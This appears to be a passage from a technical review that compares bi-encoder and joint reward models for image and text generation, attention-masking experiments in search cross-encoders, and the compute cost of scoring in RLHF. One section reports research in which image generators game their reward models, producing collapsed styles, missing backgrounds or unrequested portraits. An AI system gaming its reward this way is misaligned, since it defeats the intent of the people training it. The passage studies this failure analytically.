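| Aesthetic predictor | image only | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| PickScore | read separately | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | read separately | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| ImageReward | read jointly | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
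| HPSv3 | read jointly | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 has the highest accuracy in every column. Its largest lead is on HPDv3, which comes from the same collection as its training data. ImageReward, the older joint model, does worse than PickScore and HPSv2 on HPDv2 and HPDv3, and HPSv2 slightly beats it even on ImageReward's own test set. Ma and colleagues also ranked 11 image generators by each reward model's average scores. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward.

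The aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt, yet its accuracy on HPDv2 is 76.8%, higher than ImageReward's. Many human choices between images therefore seem to depend on how good the image looks. A scorer can predict those choices without comparing the image with the prompt, so preference accuracy is a weak test of encoding the prompt and image jointly.

In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Ma and colleagues trained CLIP and two sizes of Qwen2-VL under what they call identical training conditions.

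| Base model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The joint model with 2 billion parameters does worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets, while the one with 7 billion does better on all four. On HPDv3, moving from CLIP to the small joint model adds 2.8 points, and moving from 2 to 7 billion parameters adds another 10.6. So the size of the base model mattered more here than whether the model read the prompt and image together. The comparison may favor CLIP over the 2B model, because CLIP was already pretrained to score how well an image matches a text.

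### Which rewards image training uses

Bi-encoder rewards are still in regular use. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on Flow-GRPO, the first successful use of GRPO for image generation. PickScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, often appear in the image experiments the paper summarizes, as does GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains the objects, colors, positions and numbers that the prompt asks for. Other recent experiments train generators on HPSv3 and its successors. All of this is published research, and commercial labs may use different rewards.

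Higher preference accuracy doesn't guarantee better training results. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reward models on inpainting, which is filling in a missing part of an image. The generator produced 16 candidates for each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a preference pair. The generator then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no further scores during training. GPT-4 graded the results.

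On one benchmark, the generator BrushNet had an average grade of 79.4 before training. Training with PickScore raised it to 82.7, compared with 80.6 for HPSv3 and 80.3 for ImageReward. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, raised it to 81.6. For another generator, FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 raised the average grade the most, from 83.9 to 84.7, followed by HPSv3 at 84.6. On a second benchmark, the best single reward model was again PickScore for BrushNet and HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill.

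Bi-encoders gave the best result for both generators, ahead of much larger joint models. Some of the differences are tiny, though, and the grades come from GPT-4 rather than people. Inpainting leaves part of the image fixed, and DPO scores the candidates only once, so the generator has less opportunity to exploit the reward than under GRPO.

### Word order, position and counting

The weaknesses of CLIP-style scorers are clearer in tests that require a close reading of the prompt. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models one image and two captions, only one of which was correct. With a single image, its beauty can't affect the result, and guessing gets 50%.

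| Test | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects, different arrangement (Winoground) | 55.4 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 66.9 |
| Attributes swapped between objects (SugarCrepe) | 71.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 83.9 | 72.1 |
| Spatial relations (CV-Bench) | 53.5 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 79.1 |
| Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 85.9 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 57.8 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
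| Counting up to ten (CountBench) | 82.6 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 87.2 |

CLIP's training is a plausible cause of its poor results. CLIP can match a picture of a black mug with red liquid to its caption by detecting only a mug, black and red. A batch of web images will rarely contain a second caption about a red mug with black liquid, so encoding which color belongs to which object would do little to reduce the training loss. If so, the problem lies in the training and could occur even if the vectors had enough room for the information.

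ImageReward beats every other model in the table on swapped attributes, and its cross-attention seems to help there. But it scores near chance on spatial relations and positions, and worst of the five models on CountBench. HPSv3 does far better on relations and positions but only matches plain CLIP on swapped attributes. Reading the prompt and image together is therefore not enough to fix these weaknesses. HPSv3's advantage on relations also can't be attributed to joint reading alone, because its base model is much larger and was pretrained differently.

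Preference training can even damage abilities the base model had. Su and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without any preference training by asking it whether the image was a good image of the caption and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. It averaged 89.4% across all the visual tests, compared with 76.5% for HPSv3. They present Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may come from using different base models. However, Su and colleagues saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ImageReward's data. Updating fewer weights made the drop only slightly smaller.

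They explain the loss by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = a(y) + b(x, y)

Here a(y) is the average reward of image y over all prompts, and b(x, y) is what remains, which depends on the match with prompt x. In an ordinary preference pair, one prompt comes with two images, and the score gap is

a(y_c) − a(y_r) + b(x, y_c) − b(x, y_r)

The model can widen this gap through the term a alone, by learning which images look good. If a pair instead has one image and two prompts, x_c and x_r, a(y) cancels and the gap is b(x_c, y) − b(x_r, y), so the model can widen it only by learning which prompt fits the image.

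Su and colleagues converted existing datasets into 37,444 pairs with one image and two prompts and mixed them with 119,765 ordinary pairs. The reward model trained on this mix did much better on the visual tests than other preference-trained models, and its accuracy on ImageReward's test set was 66.3%, about the same as HPSv3's. When it was used to pick the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, the GenEval score was 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. The architecture stayed the same, so the improvement came from the data. The same kind of pairs could also train a CLIP-style scorer, though it is unclear how much they would help.

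The split takes a simple form in a bi-encoder. Averaging PickScore's formula over all prompts gives

a(y) = T · (m · E_img(y))

where m is the average prompt vector. An image whose vector points more in the direction of m gets a higher average score, so a generator can raise its average reward by moving its images in that direction.

### How image generators exploit their rewards

Generators learn to raise their scores in ways that have little to do with the prompt. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on several rewards. With human-preference rewards (HPSv2.1 and PickScore), outputs often collapsed into recurring styles, colors and visual templates. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the collapse, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar exploitation once they had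 reached similar rewards.

Separate encoding can't be the only cause of exploitation, because Liang and colleagues found that exploitation was typically worse with rule-based rewards. When they trained on GenEval alone, the generator often produced the right objects but left out or simplified the background, which GenEval doesn't check. Adding a human-preference reward delayed the problem but didn't eliminate it.

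Generators can also exploit reward models that encode the prompt and output together, such as HPSv3. Su and colleagues found that training a generator with HPSv3 as the reward model pushed it toward photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt. When asked for a 2D vector illustration of a logo on a white background, the generator returned a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

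A reward model's training data often determines which style it favors. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the inpainting study, found that HPSv2 favors bright images with intricate compositions and vivid colors, while PickScore tends the opposite way. Both are bi-encoders built on CLIP, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference, which the paper traces to the training data. The style of the images also depends on how one uses the reward. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select and refine images over several rounds, the colors became too saturated.

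The survey by Liu and colleagues describes one proposed fix, D²-Align, which looks for a direction in the embedding space that represents the reward model's bias and removes it from the reward signal. For a bi-encoder, the average prompt vector m would be a natural direction to examine, but removing it completely would also remove the preference for images that look good.

Another approach updates the reward model as generators change. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 comparisons between images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image. This resembles GRPO, where the reward model also has to compare outputs of one policy. The new model also takes the stage of training as an input. In a test with 100 prompts, 12 annotators preferred images from a generator trained with HPSv3++ to those from one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

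During training, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as the images became more alike, while HPSv3++'s rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The paper treats this as a sign that the new model can still distinguish good images from bad. But HPSv3++'s training explicitly rewarded larger spreads, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the human comparison is better evidence.

### Why the image results may not carry over to text

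Images are easier for bi-encoders to score than text, because an image prompt usually describes the output. "A red mug on a blue table" lists what the image should contain, while "What is 17 × 24?" requires the text encoder to work out the answer. Human preferences between images also depend heavily on how attractive the images are, which a scorer can judge without the prompt. A scorer can judge the fluency of text without the prompt too, but whether an answer is correct depends on the question.

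The nearest equivalent in text is a reward for semantic similarity, which compares the output y with a reference answer y*:

r(y, y*) = g(y) · g(y*) / (|g(y)| |g(y*)|)

The encoder g processes the two texts separately, so this is a bi-encoder, but it doesn't take the prompt as input. Someone has already answered the question in the reference, which removes the hardest part of the prompt encoder's task. The encoder only has to detect whether two answers mean the same thing.

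Measuring whether an output agrees with a reference answer can be difficult. Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe for children". One output is "The drug is not safe for children", and another is "Children can take this medicine without danger". ROUGE-1, an older measure that counts shared words, scores the wrong answer 0.92 and the correct one 0.15. A good embedding model should place the correct answer close to the reference, but it may also place the wrong one close, because it shares the reference's topic and differs from it by one word. A language model judge that processes the question, reference and output together can check for the "not" directly, but it takes more compute.

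Good results with a reward based on similarity to a reference would be weak evidence that a bi-encoder works well for comparing prompt and output. Some reference-based scorers aren't bi-encoders, because they take the output and the reference as one input.

### Small heads on frozen embeddings

A reward model can encode the prompt and output jointly even if developers train only a small scoring layer, or head, on embeddings from a frozen language model. Such a model can look like a bi-encoder because developers can compute each embedding once and reuse it, so training takes little compute. But if they embed the prompt and output as one text, the output's tokens still attend to the prompt, and the score is the standard r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). The encoding is separate only if they could compute the output's vector before knowing the prompt.

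If they embed the two texts separately, the choice of head matters a great deal. The simplest one puts the two vectors side by side and applies a linear layer:

r(x, y) = w_1 · f(x) + w_2 · g(y)

Two outputs to the same prompt share the term w_1 · f(x), so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. The difference is w_2 · (g(y_c) − g(y_r)), which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model ranks any two outputs in the same order for every prompt. If it scores "408" above "407" for one question, it does so for all of them. For the ranking to depend on the prompt, the head has to combine the vectors in some other way, for example with a dot product or a small nonlinear network.

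### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published controlled comparison of separate and joint encoding of prompt and output for general text reward models. Such an experiment would start from one language model and one set of preference pairs and train four versions:

- a standard reward model that reads the prompt and output together
- a bi-encoder that compares their vectors with a dot product
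- a model that encodes them separately and combines the vectors with a small nonlinear network
- a model that sees only the output

The last version would show how many preferences a scorer can predict without reading the prompt. If it did nearly as well as the standard reward model, the test data would be too easy to tell the designs apart. The results should also be broken down by type of prompt, since a bi-encoder might do well on tone and style but badly on math or detailed instructions. Text versions of the pairs from Su and colleagues, each with one output and two prompts, would directly test whether each model uses the prompt.

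Measuring accuracy on fixed pairs wouldn't be enough, because the inpainting results show that a less accurate reward model can be better to train on. The experiment would also need to train the same policy against each version with GRPO and have people judge the outputs at several points during training. Repeating it with base models of several sizes would show whether the gap shrinks with model size, as it appears to for the Qwen3 search models.

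## How much interaction between the two texts is needed

Search researchers have built several designs that allow more interaction than a bi-encoder's single dot product but less than a full cross-encoder. To find out which connections between tokens matter, they have also stopped some tokens in cross-encoders from attending to (drawing information from) others, and found that a cross-encoder can judge relevance almost as well with far fewer connections.

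### Several vectors for one text

The poly-encoder adds a small amount of interaction to a bi-encoder. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, designed it mainly for dialogue, where a model has to pick the right reply to a conversation. The reply gets a single vector y, as in a bi-encoder. The conversation gets m vectors, c_1 to c_m, each a different weighted average of its token vectors. The score is

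s = Σ_i w_i (c_i · y), where w_i = e^(c_i · y) / Σ_k e^(c_k · y)

This score is a weighted average of m dot products, with larger dot products getting larger weights. If the dot products are 5, 1 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.98 and the score is 4.9. One relevant part of a conversation can therefore produce a high score even if the rest has nothing to do with the reply.

On ConvAI2, a test with 20 candidate replies per conversation, a bi-encoder built on BERT picked the right reply 81.7% of the time. A poly-encoder with 64 vectors reached 83.7% and a cross-encoder 84.8%. But a bi-encoder pretrained on Reddit conversations also reached 84.8%, so more suitable pretraining data helped as much as full interaction did. (The same pretraining raised the cross-encoder to 87.9%.)

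Picking a reply in ConvAI2 is similar to reward modeling but easier. The 19 wrong replies are random messages from the test data, while a reward model has to compare outputs that all respond to the same prompt.

### One vector per token

Late interaction keeps a vector for every token of both texts. In Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, the score is a sum of maximum similarities, or MaxSim:

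s(q, d) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

Here q_i and d_j are the vectors of the i-th query token and the j-th document token, each with length 1. The formula adds up each query token's similarity to its most similar document token.

Suppose the query is "hygienist salary Nebraska" and a document consists of the words "Omaha hygienist pay". With made-up similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Query token | Omaha | hygienist | pay | Maximum |
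|---|---|---|---|---|
| hygienist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| salary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nebraska | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. A second document, "Nebraska dentist salary", might have maximums of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 2.3, so the document about hygienists wins. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) notes that MaxSim becomes keyword matching if identical tokens have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0. The document about dentists would then win by 2 to 1.

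Khattab and Zaharia compared ColBERT with a cross-encoder built on the same BERT model and trained with the same loss. Both reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages from MS MARCO. ColBERT's MRR@10 was 0.349 and the cross-encoder's was 0.360. In smaller versions of ColBERT, replacing the token vectors with a single long vector per text made the results considerably worse. Replacing the maximum with an average also made them worse, probably because every unrelated word in a document then lowers the score.

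A more recent comparison shows a larger gap. In *MICE*, Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) trained both designs starting from MiniLM, a small relative of BERT with 33 million parameters. On MS MARCO and two related test sets, late interaction averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.575 and the cross-encoder 0.641. On BEIR, the scores were 0.406 and 0.440.

MaxSim would probably make a poor reward for training a policy. If the existing token vectors stayed the same, adding tokens to an output could raise the maximums but not lower them, so it would never reduce the score. An output that repeated the prompt would match every prompt token almost perfectly. In practice, a token's vector depends on the text around it, and training could teach the encoder to resist some of these exploits. But the formula has no term for false statements, and the prompt encoder would still have to work out the answer in advance,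 as in a bi-encoder.

### Joining the texts partway through the network

Another compromise is to encode the texts separately in the lower layers and jointly in the upper ones. Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *DeFormer*, noticed that when BERT processes a passage with different questions, the passage's vectors change little in the lower layers and more in the upper ones. They therefore processed the passage and question separately in the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, so the model can compute the passage's vectors up to that point before any question arrives.

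On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the score fell from 88.5 to 87.1. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on reading questions from school exams and by 1.0 on yes/no questions. Cao and colleagues also tested two tasks with pairs of sentences, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and by 0.2 for recognizing duplicate questions. Two datasets are weak evidence, but they suggest that checking an inference needs more interaction than recognizing a similar meaning does.

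MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to search in *Efficient Document Re-Ranking for Transformers by Precomputing Term Representations*. They varied the number of separate layers in their method, PreTTR. The table shows its results on web pages and news articles. P@20 is the share of the top 20 results that are relevant. ERR@20 and nDCG@20 also account for how relevant each result is.

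| Separate layers (of 12) | Web P@20 | Web ERR@20 | News P@20 | News nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.436 |
| 7 | 0.318 | 0.226 | 0.366 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.230 | 0.358 | 0.404 |
| 11 | 0.338 | 0.194 | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| BM25 only | 0.237 | 0.142 | 0.312 | 0.414 |

On web pages, a model with a single joint layer finds about as many relevant results as the full cross-encoder, but it is worse at ranking the most relevant ones first, and its ERR@20 is almost a third lower. On news articles, the model with seven separate layers finds more relevant results than BM25, but its nDCG@20 is no better. The web test has only 50 queries, so its smaller differences may be noise.

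The final layer can do very little by itself. Only the front marker's vector affects the score at that point, so that one vector has to hold the whole query when the marker attends to the document. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that a single joint layer works better on the web test because its queries average 2.0 words, compared with 2.7 for the news test. If a difference of 0.7 words matters that much, one joint layer is unlikely to be enough for a prompt with several paragraphs of instructions.

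The loss of fine distinctions would also matter for reward models, especially in best-of-n with a large n.

### Stopping the query from attending to the document

Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, processed the query and document together in every layer but made the attention between them one-way. Query tokens could attend only to other query tokens. Document tokens could still attend to the query, and the front marker could attend to everything. They reasoned that a search engine needs to know whether a document is relevant to a query, but not whether the query is relevant to the document.

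They started from a small MiniLM cross-encoder and fine-tuned it further with the new attention pattern. In separate versions, they also limited how far each document token could attend within the document. The table shows the average nDCG@10 for reranking BM25's top 100 passages in four years of the TREC Deep Learning competition, which uses MS MARCO data.

| Each passage token can attend to | Query can attend to passage | Query can't attend to passage |
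|---|---|---|
| the whole passage | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| 4 tokens on either side | 0.615 | 0.612 |
| 1 token on either side | 0.607 | 0.596 |
| no other passage token | 0.572 | 0.560 |

Blocking the query's attention to the passage lowers the score by 0.004. Schlatt and colleagues tested this one-way model against the two-way model and found them equivalent to within 0.02. That margin is generous, since cross-encoders beat well-trained bi-encoders of the same size by at most about 0.04 on ordinary passages, but the measured difference is much smaller. On full documents, with a window of 64 tokens on either side, the one-way model scored slightly higher than the two-way model, 0.590 against 0.582.

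More surprisingly, the model in the bottom row keeps about 90% of the original score even though its passage tokens can't attend to each other directly. Some information still passes between them through the front marker, but the model works almost like a keyword matcher. Judging relevance seems to depend much more on which words match than on how the passage's words relate to each other.

### Stopping the document from attending to the query

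*MICE* blocks the opposite direction. Vast and colleagues based this choice on earlier research into how cross-encoders work internally, including *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025). That paper found that a cross-encoder had learned something like BM25, but matching words by meaning. Some attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) match query words with similar words in the document. Later heads add up these matches and appear to give rarer words more weight. In this account, the query tokens collect the matches, and the front marker then gathers them from those tokens.

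This suggested that some other routes were unnecessary, and Vast and colleagues blocked them in steps. Each step keeps the previous blocks:

- Mask 0 stops the front marker and the separators from passing on information about the texts.
- Mask 1 stops the front marker from attending to the document, so it has to get everything from the query tokens.
- Mask 2 stops document tokens from attending to the query.
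- Mask 3 also stops query tokens from attending to the document in the lower layers, which makes the two texts fully separate there.

They trained a new cross-encoder for each mask, using MiniLM and Ettin-32M, a newer model of about the same size. They also trained MiniLM with the one-way pattern from Schlatt and colleagues, but without its limits on attention within the document. In the table, "familiar" is the average nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and two years of TREC Deep Learning, and "BEIR" is the average over 13 datasets from other fields.

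| Attention pattern | MiniLM, familiar | MiniLM, BEIR | Ettin, familiar | Ettin, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.638 | 0.447 | 0.610 | 0.483 |
| Mask 0 | 0.639 | 0.463 | 0.608 | 0.478 |
| Mask 1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.487 |
| Mask 2 | 0.630 | 0.490 | 0.601 | 0.467 |
| Mask 3 | 0.626 | 0.472 | 0.599 | 0.428 |
| Query can't attend to document | 0.630 | 0.449 | – | – |

On familiar data, Mask 2 lowers both models' scores by less than 0.01. On BEIR, it raises MiniLM's score by 0.043 and lowers Ettin's by 0.016. Vast and colleagues suggest that the masks keep a model from learning accidental patterns in its training data. However, their unmasked MiniLM may have been a weak baseline, because a publicly available MiniLM cross-encoder with full attention scored 0.495 on BEIR in their tests, about the same as their masked models.

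With Mask 3, the largest number of separate layers that didn't hurt accuracy on familiar data was four of 12 for MiniLM and six of 10 for Ettin. So interaction has to begin about a third of the way up MiniLM and just past the middle of Ettin. On BEIR, even this much separation lowered accuracy, especially for Ettin.

The masks only work if the model is trained with them. When Vast and colleagues applied Mask 2 to the public MiniLM cross-encoder, which had been trained without it, the model's score on familiar data fell from 0.649 to 0.497. A cross-encoder trained without the masks uses the routes they block, but a model that never had those routes can learn to work without them.

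Vast and colleagues used these results to build a reranker that needs less computation. It encodes both texts separately in the lower layers, then freezes the document's vectors and updates only the query tokens and the front marker. With 32 query tokens and 477 document tokens, the upper layers update only a small fraction of the input. The reranker also drops some of the top layers. The MiniLM version has four layers that encode the texts separately and three interaction layers. It needs 2.5 times fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs) per score than the full cross-encoder, even without storing any document vectors in advance.

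In this experiment, that version scored lower than the full cross-encoder on familiar data (0.625 against 0.641) but higher on BEIR (0.497 against 0.440). About half of the BEIR gain comes from two of the 13 datasets, ArguAna and SciFact. An Ettin version with three separate layers and four interaction layers needs 2.1 times fewer FLOPs, but its score fell from 0.624 to 0.605 on familiar data and from 0.484 to 0.479 on BEIR.

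### One direction is nearly enough

Schlatt and colleagues claimed only that their pattern did about as well as full attention, and the newer experiment by Vast and colleagues supports this. Vast and colleagues write that their results contradict the earlier choice of direction, because the pattern didn't improve on full attention. On familiar data, the two directions both score 0.630.

The two patterns differ on BEIR, where Mask 2 scores 0.490 and the pattern from Schlatt and colleagues scores 0.449. The direction of attention doesn't seem to explain the difference, because MiniLM's gain had already appeared with Mask 1, before Vast and colleagues blocked either direction between the texts, and the score fell slightly when they added Mask 2. Mask 1 also can't be combined with Schlatt and colleagues' pattern. If neither the query tokens nor the front marker could attend to the document, no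 information from the document would reach the score.

Together, the studies support the more limited conclusion that a small cross-encoder trained with attention in only one direction loses at most about 0.01 on familiar data, whichever direction is used. A possible explanation comes from *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026), which traced how information moves through three cross-encoders. It found that attention from query to document and from document to query is equally important until the later layers, and that matching heads connect similar tokens in both directions. A match between "salary" and "pay" carries the same information whether the network records it at the query token or the document token, so recording it once may be enough.

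### Reward models already use one direction

The usual reward model is causal, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the output can attend to the prompt but the prompt can't attend to the output. The model computes its score from the last token, as a search cross-encoder does from the front marker.

This is the pattern that Schlatt and colleagues tested, except that tokens also can't attend to later tokens in their own text. The standard reward model is therefore a one-directional cross-encoder. In every layer, its vectors for the prompt are the same whatever the output is, so developers can compute them once and reuse them for every output in a group. DeFormer and PreTTR separate the texts only in the lower layers, so they wouldn't let developers compute any more of the prompt in advance.

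The direction in *MICE* would let developers store the output instead. In a causal model, they could do this by putting the output first and the prompt last. But this would save work only if they scored the same output several times, for example against different sets of instructions, which is unusual in RLHF.

Putting the output first could also make errors harder to find. With a 20-token prompt and an 800-token proof, the network can compare the proof with the problem at each of the proof's 800 tokens in the usual order, but only at the prompt's 20 tokens in the reverse order. *MICE* works well even though search queries are also short, but matching a few words takes less computation than checking a proof.

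Zang (2025) argues in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* that causal (one-way) attention is a weakness in reward models. In one experiment, Zang trained a reward model on conversations, then hid increasing amounts of each test conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was hidden, which Zang takes as evidence that causal attention makes the model neglect earlier text. But causal attention only blocks access to later tokens. The hidden text also came mainly from the prompt, which is the same for both outputs, so the result may only mean that many preferences in this dataset can be predicted without the prompt.

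Zang's proposed remedy uses a BERT-style teacher that reads both outputs together with two-way attention. The reward model learns to imitate the teacher's attention patterns. GPT-4o then compared policies trained against this reward model with policies trained against a standard one. Excluding ties, it preferred the new policies 61% of the time for helpfulness, 66% for harmlessness and 62% for summarization. The finished reward model is still causal, so these gains came from better training, not from two-way attention when scoring. The teacher also sees both outputs at once, a separate change that could explain some of the improvement.

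### Relevance may need less interaction than correctness

The masking studies don't establish that one direction is enough for reward models. They used encoders with tens of millions of parameters to judge whether a passage was relevant, whereas reward models often have billions and have to judge whether an output is good. Restricting attention might hurt larger models less, but judging whether an output is good is a harder task.

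Search cross-encoders may need so little interaction because much of their work is matching words. A passage that mentions hygienists, pay and Omaha is probably relevant even if its figures are wrong. A reward model has to detect the wrong figures. In a proof, the order of the steps matters, and a single missing "not" can reverse the conclusion. A scorer whose output tokens couldn't attend to each other might keep 90% of its accuracy at judging relevance and still be useless for checking proofs.

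Causal reward models let the output's tokens attend to the prompt and to everything earlier in the output, so they keep the connections that a step-by-step check seems to need most. But they can't reread the prompt in light of the output. This could matter if the output reveals that a word in the prompt was ambiguous, or if one instruction in a long list becomes relevant only because of something the output did.

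Developers could test this without changing the architecture by adding a second copy of the prompt after the output. The second copy's tokens could attend to the output, and the last one would provide the score. If a reward model trained this way were no more accurate than a standard one, even on long and detailed prompts, the missing direction of attention would probably not matter much. The extra tokens also give the network more computation, so the comparison would need a control in which only the last token of the second copy can attend to the output.

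## What separate encoding saves in search and in RLHF

Search engines use bi-encoders, despite their lower accuracy, because they require much less computation than cross-encoders. Suppose a collection has one million documents of 200 tokens each, and a query has 10 tokens. A cross-encoder processes every document together with the query, so one query requires processing 1,000,000 × (200 + 10) = 210 million tokens. A bi-encoder with stored document vectors processes only the 10 query tokens, then looks up the nearest document vectors.

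The lookup takes very little compute. Comparing the query with each of a million documents takes a million dot products, which at 768 dimensions is about 1.5 billion FLOPs. A transformer uses roughly two FLOPs per parameter on each token, so an encoder with 100 million parameters would use about the same amount to encode eight tokens. Approximate indexes reduce the compute further by skipping most of the comparisons.

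The engine must first encode the collection, which takes 200 million tokens. A cross-encoder would need slightly more than that to score the whole collection for a single query, so storing the vectors saves tokens from the first query. Reranking 100 candidates with a cross-encoder then adds 21,000 tokens per query.

### The same count for a group of outputs

Suppose an RLHF prompt has P tokens and each of the G outputs in its group has R tokens. A reward model that processes each prompt-output pair from scratch handles G(P + R) tokens. If it computes the prompt once and reuses the result, it handles P + GR. A bi-encoder also handles P + GR, because it encodes the prompt and each output once. The table shows two cases with G = 16: an ordinary question with a long answer, and a short answer about a very long document.

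| Scoring method | Tokens | P = 500, R = 1,000 | P = 50,000, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, prompt repeated | G(P + R) | 24,000 | 808,000 |
| Joint, prompt computed once | P + GR | 16,500 | 58,000 |
| Bi-encoder | P + GR | 16,500 | 58,000 |

Processing the prompt once saves 31% of the tokens in the first case and 93% in the second. Switching to a bi-encoder saves no further tokens. Its advantage in search comes from storing the documents' vectors, but the outputs in RLHF are new, so every design has to process them.

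A bi-encoder still avoids some work, because its output tokens don't attend to the prompt, and it saves more when the prompt is longer. For example, a reward model roughly the shape of Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. By the rule above, it uses 16 billion FLOPs per token, excluding attention. Attending to one earlier token takes about 4 × 4,096 FLOPs in each layer, or 0.52 million across all 32. Attending to a 500-token prompt therefore takes 0.26 billion FLOPs per output token, and attending to a 50,000-token prompt takes 26 billion.

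For the whole group, dropping this attention would save about 1.5% of the compute in the first case and 12% in the second. Even the second saving is modest because most of the compute goes into encoding the prompt, which the bi-encoder must also do.

A bi-encoder could avoid even that by keeping its prompt vectors from one training step to the next. In the second case, it would process only the 8,000 output tokens. This helps only if training returns to the same prompt, for example in a second pass through the data. A joint reward model could do the same, since its weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains, but it would need far more storage because it would have to keep the prompt's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use when they attend to the prompt. For a model shaped like Llama 3 8B, these take about 6.6 gigabytes for a 50,000-token prompt, while a single prompt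 vector takes 8 kilobytes.

### Computing a shared prompt once

Several training systems already process a group's prompt only once. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Grouper*, place the prompt and all the outputs in one long sequence:

[prompt, output 1, output 2, ..., output G]

Prefix Grouper encodes a shared prompt once for a group of G outputs by splitting attention into two computations. In the first, prompt tokens attend to the prompt. In the second, output tokens attend to the prompt and to earlier tokens of their own output, but not to other outputs. Each output's position numbers start right after the prompt. Every token therefore goes through the same calculation as it would if each output had its own sequence, and the paper proves that the gradients are also the same. When the prompt is much longer than the outputs, compute falls toward 1/G of what separate sequences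 require. With prompts of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens and groups of 2 to 16 outputs, Prefix Grouper reduced both FLOPs and memory in every configuration tested.

How much this helps depends on the task. *PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) collects typical prompt and output lengths for several kinds of reinforcement learning. The last column below uses these lengths to calculate the ratio of the two token counts, G(P + R) / (P + GR), for a group of 16.

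| Task | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Prompt's share | Token reduction, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages | 900–2,500 | 200–400 | 80–88% | 4.1–5.6× |
| Long documents | 18,000–121,000 | 500–2,000 | 90–99% | 6.4–14× |
| Video questions | 800–4,900 | 90–140 | 86–98% | 5.1–12× |
| Chart questions | 350–640 | 130 | 76–83% | 3.5–4.6× |
| Math and code | 100–900 | 5,000–12,000 | 2–8% | 1.02–1.08× |
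| Software agents | 1,700 | 12,800 | 13% | 1.1× |

Encoding the prompt again for each response wastes almost no compute on math and code, because the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning after a short problem. It wastes most of the compute when the prompt contains a long document.

Li and colleagues also found that computing the prompt once per group made the policy's forward and backward passes 3.8 times faster with groups of 16 and prompts that made up 83% of each sequence. The speedup expected from the token count was 4.6 times. When prompts made up only 17% of each sequence, the passes were just 1.17 times faster, even with groups of 128.

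In a full GRPO run, Qwen3-8B answered questions from retrieved passages, and the prompt made up about 95% of each sequence. The policy update became 6.1 times faster, but the whole training step only 1.9 times faster, because the update had taken 51% of the step. Even an instant update would only have doubled the step's speed.

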